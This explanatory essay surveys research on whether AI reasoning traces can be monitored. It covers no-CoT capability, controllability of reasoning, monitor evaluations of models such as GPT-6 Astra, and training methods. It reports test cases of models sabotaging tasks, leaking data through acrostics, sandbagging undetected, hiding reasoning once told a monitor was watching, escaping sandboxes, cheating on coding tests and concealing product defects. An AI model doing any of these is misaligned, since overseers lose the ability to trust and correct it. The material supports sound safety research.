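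Each score detected the problem it was designed to detect. Compared with the original model, the post-hoc model scored lower on necessity, the internalised model on substantivity, and the encoded model on paraphrasability. The drop in paraphrasability was clearest early in training and tended to fade, so a developer who checked only the final model could miss it. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the unexpected scores.

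Two of these tests were easier than they sound. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, its question still contained the correct answer, so it had little need to reason. The internalised model had been trained on irrelevant reasoning about other puzzles, which is also what the substantivity test inserts. The other models were unfamiliar with such text, which may explain part of the difference between their results and the internalised model's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that models trained intensively in one format may get inflated scores because the changes take them further from what they were trained on.

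The formula also exaggerates small changes in answers that the model is sure of, because it depends only on the ratio of the two log probabilities. If rewording lowers the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.95, paraphrasability is −0.67. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, a much bigger change, paraphrasability is only −0.40. A model that becomes more confident during training could therefore seem to develop a code even if its wording matters no more than before. Reporting the probabilities alongside the scores would make this easy to spot.

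Liu and colleagues score whole chains of thought, but most chains mix artefacts with reasoning that matters. A single odd phrase in a page of good reasoning would hardly affect any of the three scores, so a researcher who wants to know whether that phrase is an artefact has to test it separately.

### Testing one trace

Suppose someone asks a model how many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7, and it writes:

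1. Hundreds digit 7: 100 numbers. Tens digit 7: 90. Units digit 7: 90. Total 280.
2. Okay, let me think about this carefully.
3. illusions illusions illusions illusions
4. Numbers like 177 get counted twice, so count the numbers with no 7 instead.
5. That's 8 × 9 × 9 = 648, and 900 − 648 = 252.

The answer is correct, and the fourth line looks decisive. Unlike the second line, the third isn't the sort of thing people write. A researcher has confirmed that the model writes lines like the third on a properly configured server.

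Suppose the model reaches 252 in 40% of continuations from the end of line 1 and in 95% from the end of line 4. The odd word might do nothing, might give the network more room to compute, or might carry a private meaning such as "the last total was wrong". Suppose that in either of the last two cases it raises the success rate to 50%. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reach 252, and its column for line 4 assumes that the odd word does nothing.

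| Test | Line 4 | Line 2 | Line 3, if it does nothing | Line 3, if it gives room to compute | Line 3, if it has a private meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the line, keep the rest and ask for the answer | Still 252 | Still 252 | Still 252 | Still 252 | Still 252 |
| Stop after the line and force an answer | Mostly 280 | Mostly 280 | Mostly 280 | Perhaps 252 more often | Perhaps 252 more often |
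| Continue without the line, then with it | 40%, then 95% | 40%, then 40% | 40%, then 40% | 40%, then 50% | 40%, then 50% |
| Reword the line (or use another repeated word) and continue | 95% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Replace the line with dots and continue | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Deleting only line 4 doesn't show whether it matters, because line 5 still contains the answer. Forcing an answer straight after line 4 doesn't show it either, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. Resampling does show that line 4 matters, but the rise from 40% to 95% understates how much. Suppose the model immediately writes the same idea in 30% of the continuations without line 4, and those succeed 95% of the time. The other 70% must then succeed only about 16% of the time to give an average of 40%. Line 4 therefore raises the chance of success by about 79 percentage points, rather than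 55, compared with writing something different at that point.

The odd word is harder to test because its effect, if any, is small. With 100 continuations that include the word and 100 that don't, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real improvement of 10 points could easily be missed. The researcher would need about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 5 points. If the model nearly always writes "illusions" at this point, the researcher would also have to prevent this, and then use the controls for unfamiliar text.

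If the model had found 252 in an answer key before it began, it could give 252 when forced to answer after line 1, and no line would change its chance of success. The trace would be just as easy to read, and line 4 would still look like the step where the model worked out the answer.

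## Does better imitation of human text make reasoning easier to check?

Even without an answer key, a model may be able to work out an answer before it writes anything. In that case, the readable solution it then writes has no effect on its answer. How often this happens depends on how much a model can do without writing, which has increased as models have become better at predicting text.

### Why long calculations have to be written down

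Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does a small, fixed amount of work, using what the layers below it have produced for this token and earlier ones, so results only move up the stack. A calculation in which every step needs the previous step's result therefore has to stop at the top layer. Filler dots don't make room for more of these steps, because the last dot passes through no more layers than the first.

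A model's layers can only compute so many dependent steps in one pass, but writing a token gets around this limit. The token is fed back in at the first layer, so the next part of the calculation can start from that result and use all the layers again. Any chain of dependent steps too long for one pass has to go through the written text.

Suppose a problem has n steps, each of which needs the result of the last, and the network can do k of them before it has to write something. It must then write at least

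⌈n/k⌉ − 1

intermediate results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a problem of 12 steps, a network that can do three at a time must write three intermediate results. One that can do six must write one, and one that can do all 12 need not write anything. A single token can't hold much, either. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, like that of Meta's CWM, each carries at most 17 bits, so a complicated result takes several.

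This is the reasoning behind the claim by Korbak and colleagues that on hard enough tasks models must use the chain of thought as working memory. The argument is sound for an ordinary transformer, but it only sets a minimum on how much the model writes. The model could write its intermediate results in a private code and still meet that minimum. The argument also doesn't help an overseer when n is no bigger than k, and k rises if a developer adds layers or the network learns to do more with the layers it has. For example, a network that has memorised 17 × 24 needs only one step for a product that takes another network three.

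### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining increases k. When a web page jumps from "17 × 24 =" straight to "408", a network that raises its probability for "408" from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts its loss there from 3 nats to 0.7. It has to do this within its layers, because during pretraining it can't make notes before predicting the next word. Human writing often skips steps like this, as in answer sheets and the printed output below a piece of code. So although pretraining teaches a model to write its working in human words, it also teaches the model to reach answers with fewer of those words.

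This improvement barely changes perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts text. If one token in 1,000 is an answer of that kind, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the average loss by 0.0023 nats and the perplexity by about 0.2%. A model could get the same reduction from better guesses about punctuation without getting better at arithmetic.

Researchers therefore measure directly how well a model answers without any written reasoning, which they call its no-CoT capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with competition mathematics and reports a time horizon, which is the time a strong student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model came out in September, reports AISI's figures of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for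 GPT-6 Astra. AISI published a broader analysis on 2 December. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that analysis, Astra's horizon was about 40 minutes, and no model tested before it had exceeded about six.

The increase is roughly seven- to ninefold with either pair of figures. In September AISI warned that Astra's training might have included some of the problems, which would inflate its score. But the increase would disappear only if the time horizon were several times too high.

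### Two proxies for monitorability

In November 2026 an OpenAI team published a study of where this ability comes from. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It tracked no-CoT capability, measured as a time horizon, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when told to.

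Researchers found that pretrained models with lower perplexity later reason better without writing out their steps, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers conclude that as developers scale up models, monitoring them through their chains of thought will become harder.

Wang and colleagues call both no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability measures how much a model could leave out of its written reasoning, and controllability measures how well it could keep something out on purpose, but neither measures what it actually leaves out. A model that can do 17 × 24 silently may still write every step, and then the overseer loses nothing. And a model with little ability to work silently can still follow a professor's hint without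 mentioning it, because following a hint takes hardly any computation.

### Does lowering perplexity cause the loss?

In a LessWrong post of 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues for a stronger claim, that improving a base model's perplexity reliably increases the work it can do without verbalising its reasoning and so makes the model harder to monitor. The main evidence is a strong correlation between base models' perplexities and the capabilities, without chain of thought, of the models built from them. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

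A correlation across successive releases is weak evidence of a cause. If perplexity fell and the no-CoT horizon rose at each of five releases, their rank correlation would be perfect. But the horizon would also have a perfect rank correlation with anything else that rose every time, such as the number of layers, the share of model-written mathematics in the training data, or the amount of reinforcement learning.

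Some of the evidence comes from outside the big closed developers. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, mentions a check on 25 open-weight models, though its figures are best treated as provisional. The check measured perplexity on an alignment team's own code, documents and Slack messages, which the models can't have memorised because they are private. The models may still have memorised the mathematics questions, however, and models with lower perplexity tend to be larger, which often means more layers.

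The mechanism is stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation is. Training on prediction directly rewards models for calculating without writing out the steps, so at least part of the effect is probably real. OpenAI's researchers, who can see how their models were built, also describe lower perplexity as improving no-CoT reasoning, not just accompanying it.

But perplexity can't be the only thing that determines what a model can do silently, because Astra can do more than expected. According to Barlark, draganover fitted a line to OpenAI's models from before Astra and found Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. OpenAI's own line included Astra, which pulled the line towards it and made it look typical. *Astra is hard to monitor*, written in September, reached a similar view from AISI's time horizons. It estimated that Astra's general capabilities would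 account for a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, and described the rest of the jump to about 30 as "dark matter".

The step from no-CoT capability to monitorability needs its own evidence, because a model may keep writing out reasoning that it could do silently. A developer could test both steps using copies of a model saved during a single pretraining run, so that perplexity fell while the architecture and data mix stayed the same. The developer would then give each copy identical further training and measure its no-CoT capability on newly written problems and its monitorability on ordinary tasks. A second set of models could have the same perplexity but different numbers of layers. Until someone publishes such results, we can say only that lowering perplexity probably contributes to the loss of monitorability, by an unknown amount.

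### Reports about Astra's architecture

Just before Astra's release, Amir Efrati of the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. He cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development. A looped transformer processes the same text more than once before it produces a token. If a network with 60 layers ran all of them twice, it could do 120 layers' worth of dependent steps without writing anything.

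The report set off a public argument. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) wrote that safety researchers say Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. She also pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report this. Some early commenters assumed that Astra reasoned largely in "neuralese", numerical vectors that never become words.

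OpenAI's staff made narrower claims. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture changes. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, denied that the company was using neuralese models. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes all three, says OpenAI accepts that Astra uses a limited amount of recurrent depth and that this had some effect, though not a major one. The quoted statements limit how deep the computation could be, but they don't confirm how the network reaches that depth.

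Pachocki's limit rules out the worst reading of the press report, in which Astra could reason indefinitely without writing. The effect of the loop could still have been large. If the depth doubled, k could double too, and the model could then silently solve every problem with between k and 2k dependent steps. Nobody knows how many competition problems fall in that range, because the time a student needs for a problem can't be converted into the number of layers a model needs. OpenAI's November study also lists some architectural changes among the things that improve no-CoT reasoning. That is compatible with Pachocki's account, in which they aren't the main reason for the decline, but it means the architecture of later models will matter, since his statement covered only the models OpenAI had at the time.

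### Control over what gets written

When a model has to write out its reasoning, an overseer benefits if the model has little control over the text. In March 2026, it seemed safe to assume that models had little control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often kept breaking the instruction even after noting in their reasoning that they were doing so.

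Larger open-weight models had somewhat better control over their reasoning, and models had worse control when they reasoned for longer. Control fell more than tenfold during the reinforcement learning of one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the researchers' post about the work, adds that models had less control over reasoning they needed to answer correctly. That fits the necessity argument, since a model can't freely change text that has to carry intermediate results.

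By September this had changed. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. On AISI's own version of the test, Sol scored 48% and Astra 93%. The scores depend heavily on the wording of the test and the length of the reasoning, so Astra's 60.9% isn't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, but Astra scored higher than Sol on both tests. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout, as instructed. Much of GPT-5.5's reasoning on the same problem was about whether it had to follow the instruction.

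The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have reversed. Korbak wrote in September that controllability had been increasing over the course of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and that across a few generations controllability was strongly correlated with capability without a chain of thought (CoT). The Olmo experiment may have been too narrow to predict this because it trained the model only on mathematics, where the model gets no reward for following instructions about style. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that newer models reason in more complex environments, where their reasoning blends with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they train and text they leave alone. He concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively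 diminishing".

Newer models don't always have more control over their reasoning. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has more control than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's models. Nobody had noticed because the test for it didn't exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

A high score may also matter less than it seems to. Changing the style of the reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase, doesn't stop an overseer from reading it, so the bigger concern is whether models can leave things out. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that intervening on tokens in the reasoning made models better at adding text and changing its style, but mostly not at suppressing content, which suggests that suppression is a separate ability. It recommends reporting suppression separately, and notes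 that researchers have hardly tested whether controllability predicts monitorability. In AISI's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These models were explicitly told to omit the content, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

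### What monitors catch

Direct tests of monitorability go back to the GPT-5 generation of models. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale used then. They also found that a smaller model working at high reasoning effort could often match a larger one at low effort and was much easier to monitor, though it used more computation overall. The necessity argument would predict this, because a smaller model can do less per token and has to write more to reach the same answer.

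OpenAI used the same group of tests to compare Astra with Sol. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, often little or nothing. The table shows the results when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

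| Test | Gap between Astra and Sol at longer, equal lengths |
|---|---|
| Secret sabotage during an office task | Largely closes |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Largely closes |
| Health questions with evidence missing | Largely closes |
| Health questions that include a patient's opinion | Remains |
| Destructive actions | Remains |

Comparing the models at equal lengths helps explain the decline, but it makes Astra's reasoning look easier to check than it is in practice. Astra has to run at a higher effort setting to write as much as Sol, so at ordinary settings an overseer gets a shorter text. The last two rows show a different problem. Adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Longer reasoning wouldn't help an overseer notice this influence if it still left out the opinion.

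Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor had access only to the models' actions and final answers. Part of this improvement was real, since Astra's final answers disclosed using the hint more often on two tests. On the sabotage test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it did. Both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions.

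OpenAI also asked both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told them to avoid detection as well, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, OpenAI had Astra attack a decoy storage system. The monitor caught every successful attack until a message mentioned that something was reading the reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none for some attacks, although nobody had told it to hide. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

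One of these tests supported the necessity argument. OpenAI gave the models a programming job and a secret mathematics problem, and told them to hide the answer in their code. Astra normally needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved some of them during the test, but a monitor checking its reasoning and actions for irrelevant mathematics always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

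*Astra is hard to monitor* raises the good objection that a model can still write out the harmless parts of its reasoning while leaving out the parts that would reveal a plot. A model that wants to sabotage a program could write pages of genuine debugging and silently choose which bug to leave in. Only the steps that would give it away have to fit within k, and the rest of the task can be any length. The mathematics test was a hard case for the model because every step of the secret problem was out of place in a programming job.

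If reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on actions, and AISI's December tests suggest that these aren't a full substitute. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable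 are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected.

The wording of Astra's reasoning has changed much less than this. AISI found it more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's, with more unclear phrases, but still generally understandable. AISI also found preliminary evidence that the text becomes less legible in the later turns of long tasks.

Text can be readable and still reveal little about how a model reached its answer, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. OpenAI asked three models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol both named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. Its description is fluent English that a person could have written, but nothing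 in it shows how the model found the name. This was an easy case, since recalling a name takes few steps, and Astra had been told to think about something else.

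## Can training keep reasoning readable and informative?

Astra's description of a sunlit desk would pass any test of human-like wording, so a developer who wants to prevent such text has to reward something else. The developer could reward reasoning that helps a reader reach or check the answer, or reasoning that carries information about what the model goes on to do. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small models, with some success.

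### Imitating readable examples

The simplest way to get human-like wording is to train the model on more of it. A developer collects a model's successful attempts, discards those that are hard to read and fine-tunes on the rest. If the filter accepts a text y with probability a(y), the model learns to imitate

π_filtered(y) = π(y) a(y) / Σ_y′ π(y′) a(y′)

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with a(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β). Two texts with the same chance of acceptance keep their relative odds, so the filter directly changes only what it can detect. DeepSeek's readability filter for R1 and its reward for keeping to one language assessed only the form of the text, which doesn't show whether the answer depended on the written reasoning.

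Filtering for readability can even favour uninformative text. Suppose a model produces 1,000 correct solutions. In 500 it works out the answer as it writes, with false starts, and in the other 500 it already has the answer and writes a tidy explanation. If 40% of the real working and 90% of the explanations pass the filter, the training set will contain 200 examples of real working and 450 explanations. The share of explanations rises from 50% to 69%, even though every remaining example reads better than the average one did before.

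A model also doesn't necessarily learn to use the content of the reasoning it imitates. The maze-solving models of Valmeekam and colleagues did at least as well when trained on searches of the wrong maze as when trained on searches of the right one. Models also usually write the examples, and Pachocki and his co-workers found that training on such data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Filtering is an easy way to set a style before reinforcement learning, but researchers need other tests to find out whether anything besides the style has improved.

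### Writing for a weaker reader

In 2024, shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at the company tried rewarding solutions for being easy to check. They used a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. These had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

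For 17 × 24, a sneaky solution might include "17 × 4 = 58" in otherwise careful working and reach 398. After training on many such solutions, the verifier has to respond to the arithmetic, not just to a confident tone. The helpful prover then earns more reward for steps that a small model can check.

Only models took part in the training, but the effect carried over to people. People working under time limits became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore produces a clearer model and, as a by-product, one that is better at misleading people. It also reduces accuracy. Training for correctness alone produced more right answers, but people found the solutions harder to check.

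The verifier scores the finished solution, which doesn't show whether the prover found the answer that way. A prover that copied 408 from an answer key and then wrote out a perfect multiplication would earn full reward. This matters more when people want to know what the model did than when they only want to check the answer.

### Answering without the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, reward reasoning for being sufficient. The model reads a question and writes a short chain of thought. The software then removes the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the chain of thought alone. They call this "Markovian" because the prediction depends only on the latest state, which here is the reasoning text. The reward is

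R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

where π′ is a frozen copy of the original model and reasoning′ is what that copy wrote for the same question. If the trained model's working on 17 × 24 gives 408 a probability of 0.95, and the original's working gives it 0.2, the reward is 1.56. A chain of thought that says only "this one is easy" earns very little, because without the question there is nothing to work from.

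They trained Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks, allowing it 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, and compared it with a model that could still see the question when it answered. The table shows both models' accuracy.

| Task | Before training | Answer from reasoning alone | Question still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
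| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

Hiding the question reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but by 13 points on MMLU, where the facts and answer choices in the question may not have fit in the reasoning. On GSM8K, two simpler versions of the training that also hid the question reached about 62%, so much of the gap on that task seems to come from the training algorithm.

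On the addition task, Llama's reasoning before training listed the numbers and then gave a wrong total. After training, it added the numbers one at a time, as in "calculate 6 + 89 = 95", so anyone could check each step.

Viteri and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, changing characters or cutting off one end. On average, this lowered the Markovian model's accuracy by 9 points more than the other model's. They take this as evidence that the Markovian model depends more on its reasoning, but the comparison almost guarantees the result, because the other model can still read the question. In a test on Wikipedia articles, the gap was largest when they damaged all of the reasoning, which left the Markovian model with nothing to use while the other model still had the original passage.

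The better evidence comes from giving Llama's reasoning to other models. As training on GSM8K went on, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 all assigned higher probabilities to the right answers when given that reasoning. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and shouldn't be able to decode a sophisticated private code, so the useful part of the text was probably in ordinary language. This test can detect familiar words that have changed their meaning, which the KL penalty can't, because a model that had no part in the training would still read those words in the ordinary way.

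But the transfer test doesn't show which part of the text was useful. If the reasoning ends with "total 408", GPT-2 can assign 408 a higher probability by copying it, even if the earlier steps make no sense. A stricter test would remove the final number and check whether the other models could still finish the calculation.

In theory, a powerful enough model could hide the answer, or a disguised copy of the question, in text that looks like something else. Viteri and colleagues say that a KL penalty and the natural tendencies of gradient descent discourage this in practice. Their penalty has a β of 0.1, 100 times DeepSeek's, although the two rewards are on different scales. The claim is plausible for these models, but the main comparisons vary the algorithm and not the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

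Viteri and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning is faithful. Their model could work out the answer while reading the question and only then write an explanation that leads to it. They consider this unlikely for hard problems, but that judgment relies on the necessity argument, so the protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing. A model that can solve a competition problem silently could satisfy the Markovian reward by writing the answer along with some steps it didn't use.

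### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They use conditional mutual information, which measures how much seeing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, they sample n attempts at one prompt x and ask how much likelier each output oᵢ is after its own reasoning zᵢ than after a typical chain of thought from the group:

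rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Dividing by |oᵢ|, the number of tokens in the output, stops long outputs from dominating. The calculation needs no labels or monitor, so the model gets no feedback from a particular monitor that it could learn to evade. It also needs few extra samples, because GRPO already generates a group of attempts at each prompt.

Suppose four attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408, 408, 408 and 398. The answer 408 has a probability of 0.95 after each of the three correct chains and 0.05 after the wrong one, an average of 0.725. Each correct attempt gets a reward of ln(0.95/0.725), or 0.27. If 398 has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.01 after the others, the wrong attempt gets 1.35. The reward is therefore high when an answer is much more probable after its own chain than on average across the attempts, whether or not the answer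 is correct.

Anwar and colleagues limit this effect by capping the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, which would remove most of the wrong attempt's lead. They want to improve the least informative chains of thought, since the average could rise even if only the already good ones improved.

If the answer 408 were equally likely after all four chains, every attempt would score zero. The objective provides no training signal when a model gives the same answer whatever reasoning it writes, which is increasingly common on problems that models can solve without written reasoning. But most outputs that an overseer cares about, such as programs and long replies, vary more than the answer to a multiplication problem.

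The training also limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can depart from those of the starting model. It measures this with the χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_o π(o)² / π_ref(o) − 1

Suppose the starting model gives 408 a probability of 0.5 after some text, and the trained model gives it 0.9. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is 0.64. The experiments allowed an average divergence of 0.4 to 1 for a whole output.

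The χ² constraint acts on what the reasoning means in practice, which is what the model does after writing it. If training began to turn "let me check the total" into a cue for copying from an answer key, the constraint would register the change, provided the copying changed the output. But it doesn't keep the wording close to human text, so if the starting model already uses "illusions" to mean that its last total was wrong, the trained model can keep doing so.

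Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A length penalty | Combined score for legibility and coverage, out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | Cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Deceptive replies that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

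GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had scored 3.79 before the length penalty lowered its score. On graduate-level science questions like those used in training, the new training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. The science reasoning improved in evaluations by three language models from different companies. But rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this experiment, so the main problem may have been that the text was too short.

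Length explains much less of the improvement in the second experiment. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to write short programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, without revealing this in its reasoning. Mutual-information training raised the monitor's detection rate for these cheating programs to 37%. The rate was 4% for a model that was rewarded only for length and wrote just as much. False alarms stayed below 4%. Without the χ² constraint, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20%.

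The model's behaviour changed more. Cheating fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, and correct programs rose from 11% to 49%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% to 17%. The researchers combined reasoning from one version of the model with code from the other and found that most of the gain came from the new reasoning, which the original model could already turn into correct programs. The original model had often described a general solution and then written code tailored to the visible tests. Such a description gives little information about the code that follows, so it earns a low reward.

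In the third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers. It had also learned to expect that a monitor would shut it down if its reasoning revealed this. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. After the new training, the model denied a defect in 25% of cases instead of 56%, and the monitor caught most of the remaining denials. Before seeing any of the documents, the model had denied defects in under 1% of cases, so the new training only partly reversed their effect.

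Anwar and colleagues also trained undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from part of the reasoning whether a reply would be safe. For one monitor, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe replies rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, while the reasoning became slightly shorter. The reasoning became more consistent with the replies because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then refused it. But the reasoning didn't influence the replies more than it had before training.

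Evidence is mixed on whether training made the answer depend more on the reasoning. In the cheating and customer-support experiments, cutting the reasoning short changed the results more after training than before. The researchers used the resampling method of Du and colleagues on the science questions. In the model with the length penalty, the share of chains with at least one step that clearly changed the odds of the answer rose from 37% to at most 42%. Each figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

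A model could earn the reward by stating its answer early and adding nothing else useful. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting the copied answers, and monitorability hardly changed. But reasoning can predict the output perfectly and still leave out the cause. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours B, every attempt in the group has the same hint. Reasoning that supports B without mentioning the professor distinguishes the output just as well as reasoning that includes the professor's influence, so both earn the same reward.

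The researchers don't yet know whether the gains would last if the model were trained further or adapted to evade monitors. Extending the method to agents would take a lot of compute because it requires sampling and scoring many continuations of long tasks. They also say that no training objective can guarantee that a model hasn't learned to produce reasoning that looks informative while keeping the ability to conceal things.

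### When ordinary reinforcement learning helps

Training sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor even without a reward for monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and format. They mostly tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer, using the same score as Guan and colleagues.

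Most of the improvement came in the first 300 of 800 training steps, and its size depended on the data. Averaged over both models, the score rose by 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, 0.15 with a mixture of everything and 0.06 with science questions. Later training added at most 0.09, and with mathematics alone the score fell by 0.04. The contrast between early and late training is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Xiong and colleagues measured the early gain at its peak and the late gain from that peak. A lucky early score would therefore raise the first figure and lower the second.

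Training on instruction-following tasks also helped when it came last. Models that trained on the other subjects and then on these tasks reached peak scores of 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.42 and 0.54 for models trained without them. The extra stage made those runs 50% longer, which may account for part of the difference. Models that were better at following instructions, mathematics or science weren't reliably more monitorable.

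Training on hard problems helped least. After 400 steps on mathematics problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model usually got wrong, its average score was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easier problems. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, even though the model solved slightly more problems. Guan and colleagues had found longer chains of thought easier to monitor, but they compared reasoning lengths when using a model, not length limits during training. Frontier developers train on hard problems with long limits, so these results give little reason to expect that training will make reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect at their scale.

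Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied text. On several tests, versions of a model whose responses had lower entropy were easier to monitor, perhaps because the model had come to reason in a few regular ways. This loss of variety is drift from human language under Sullivan and Koller's measure, so such drift can make reasoning easier to check if the remaining patterns are clear.

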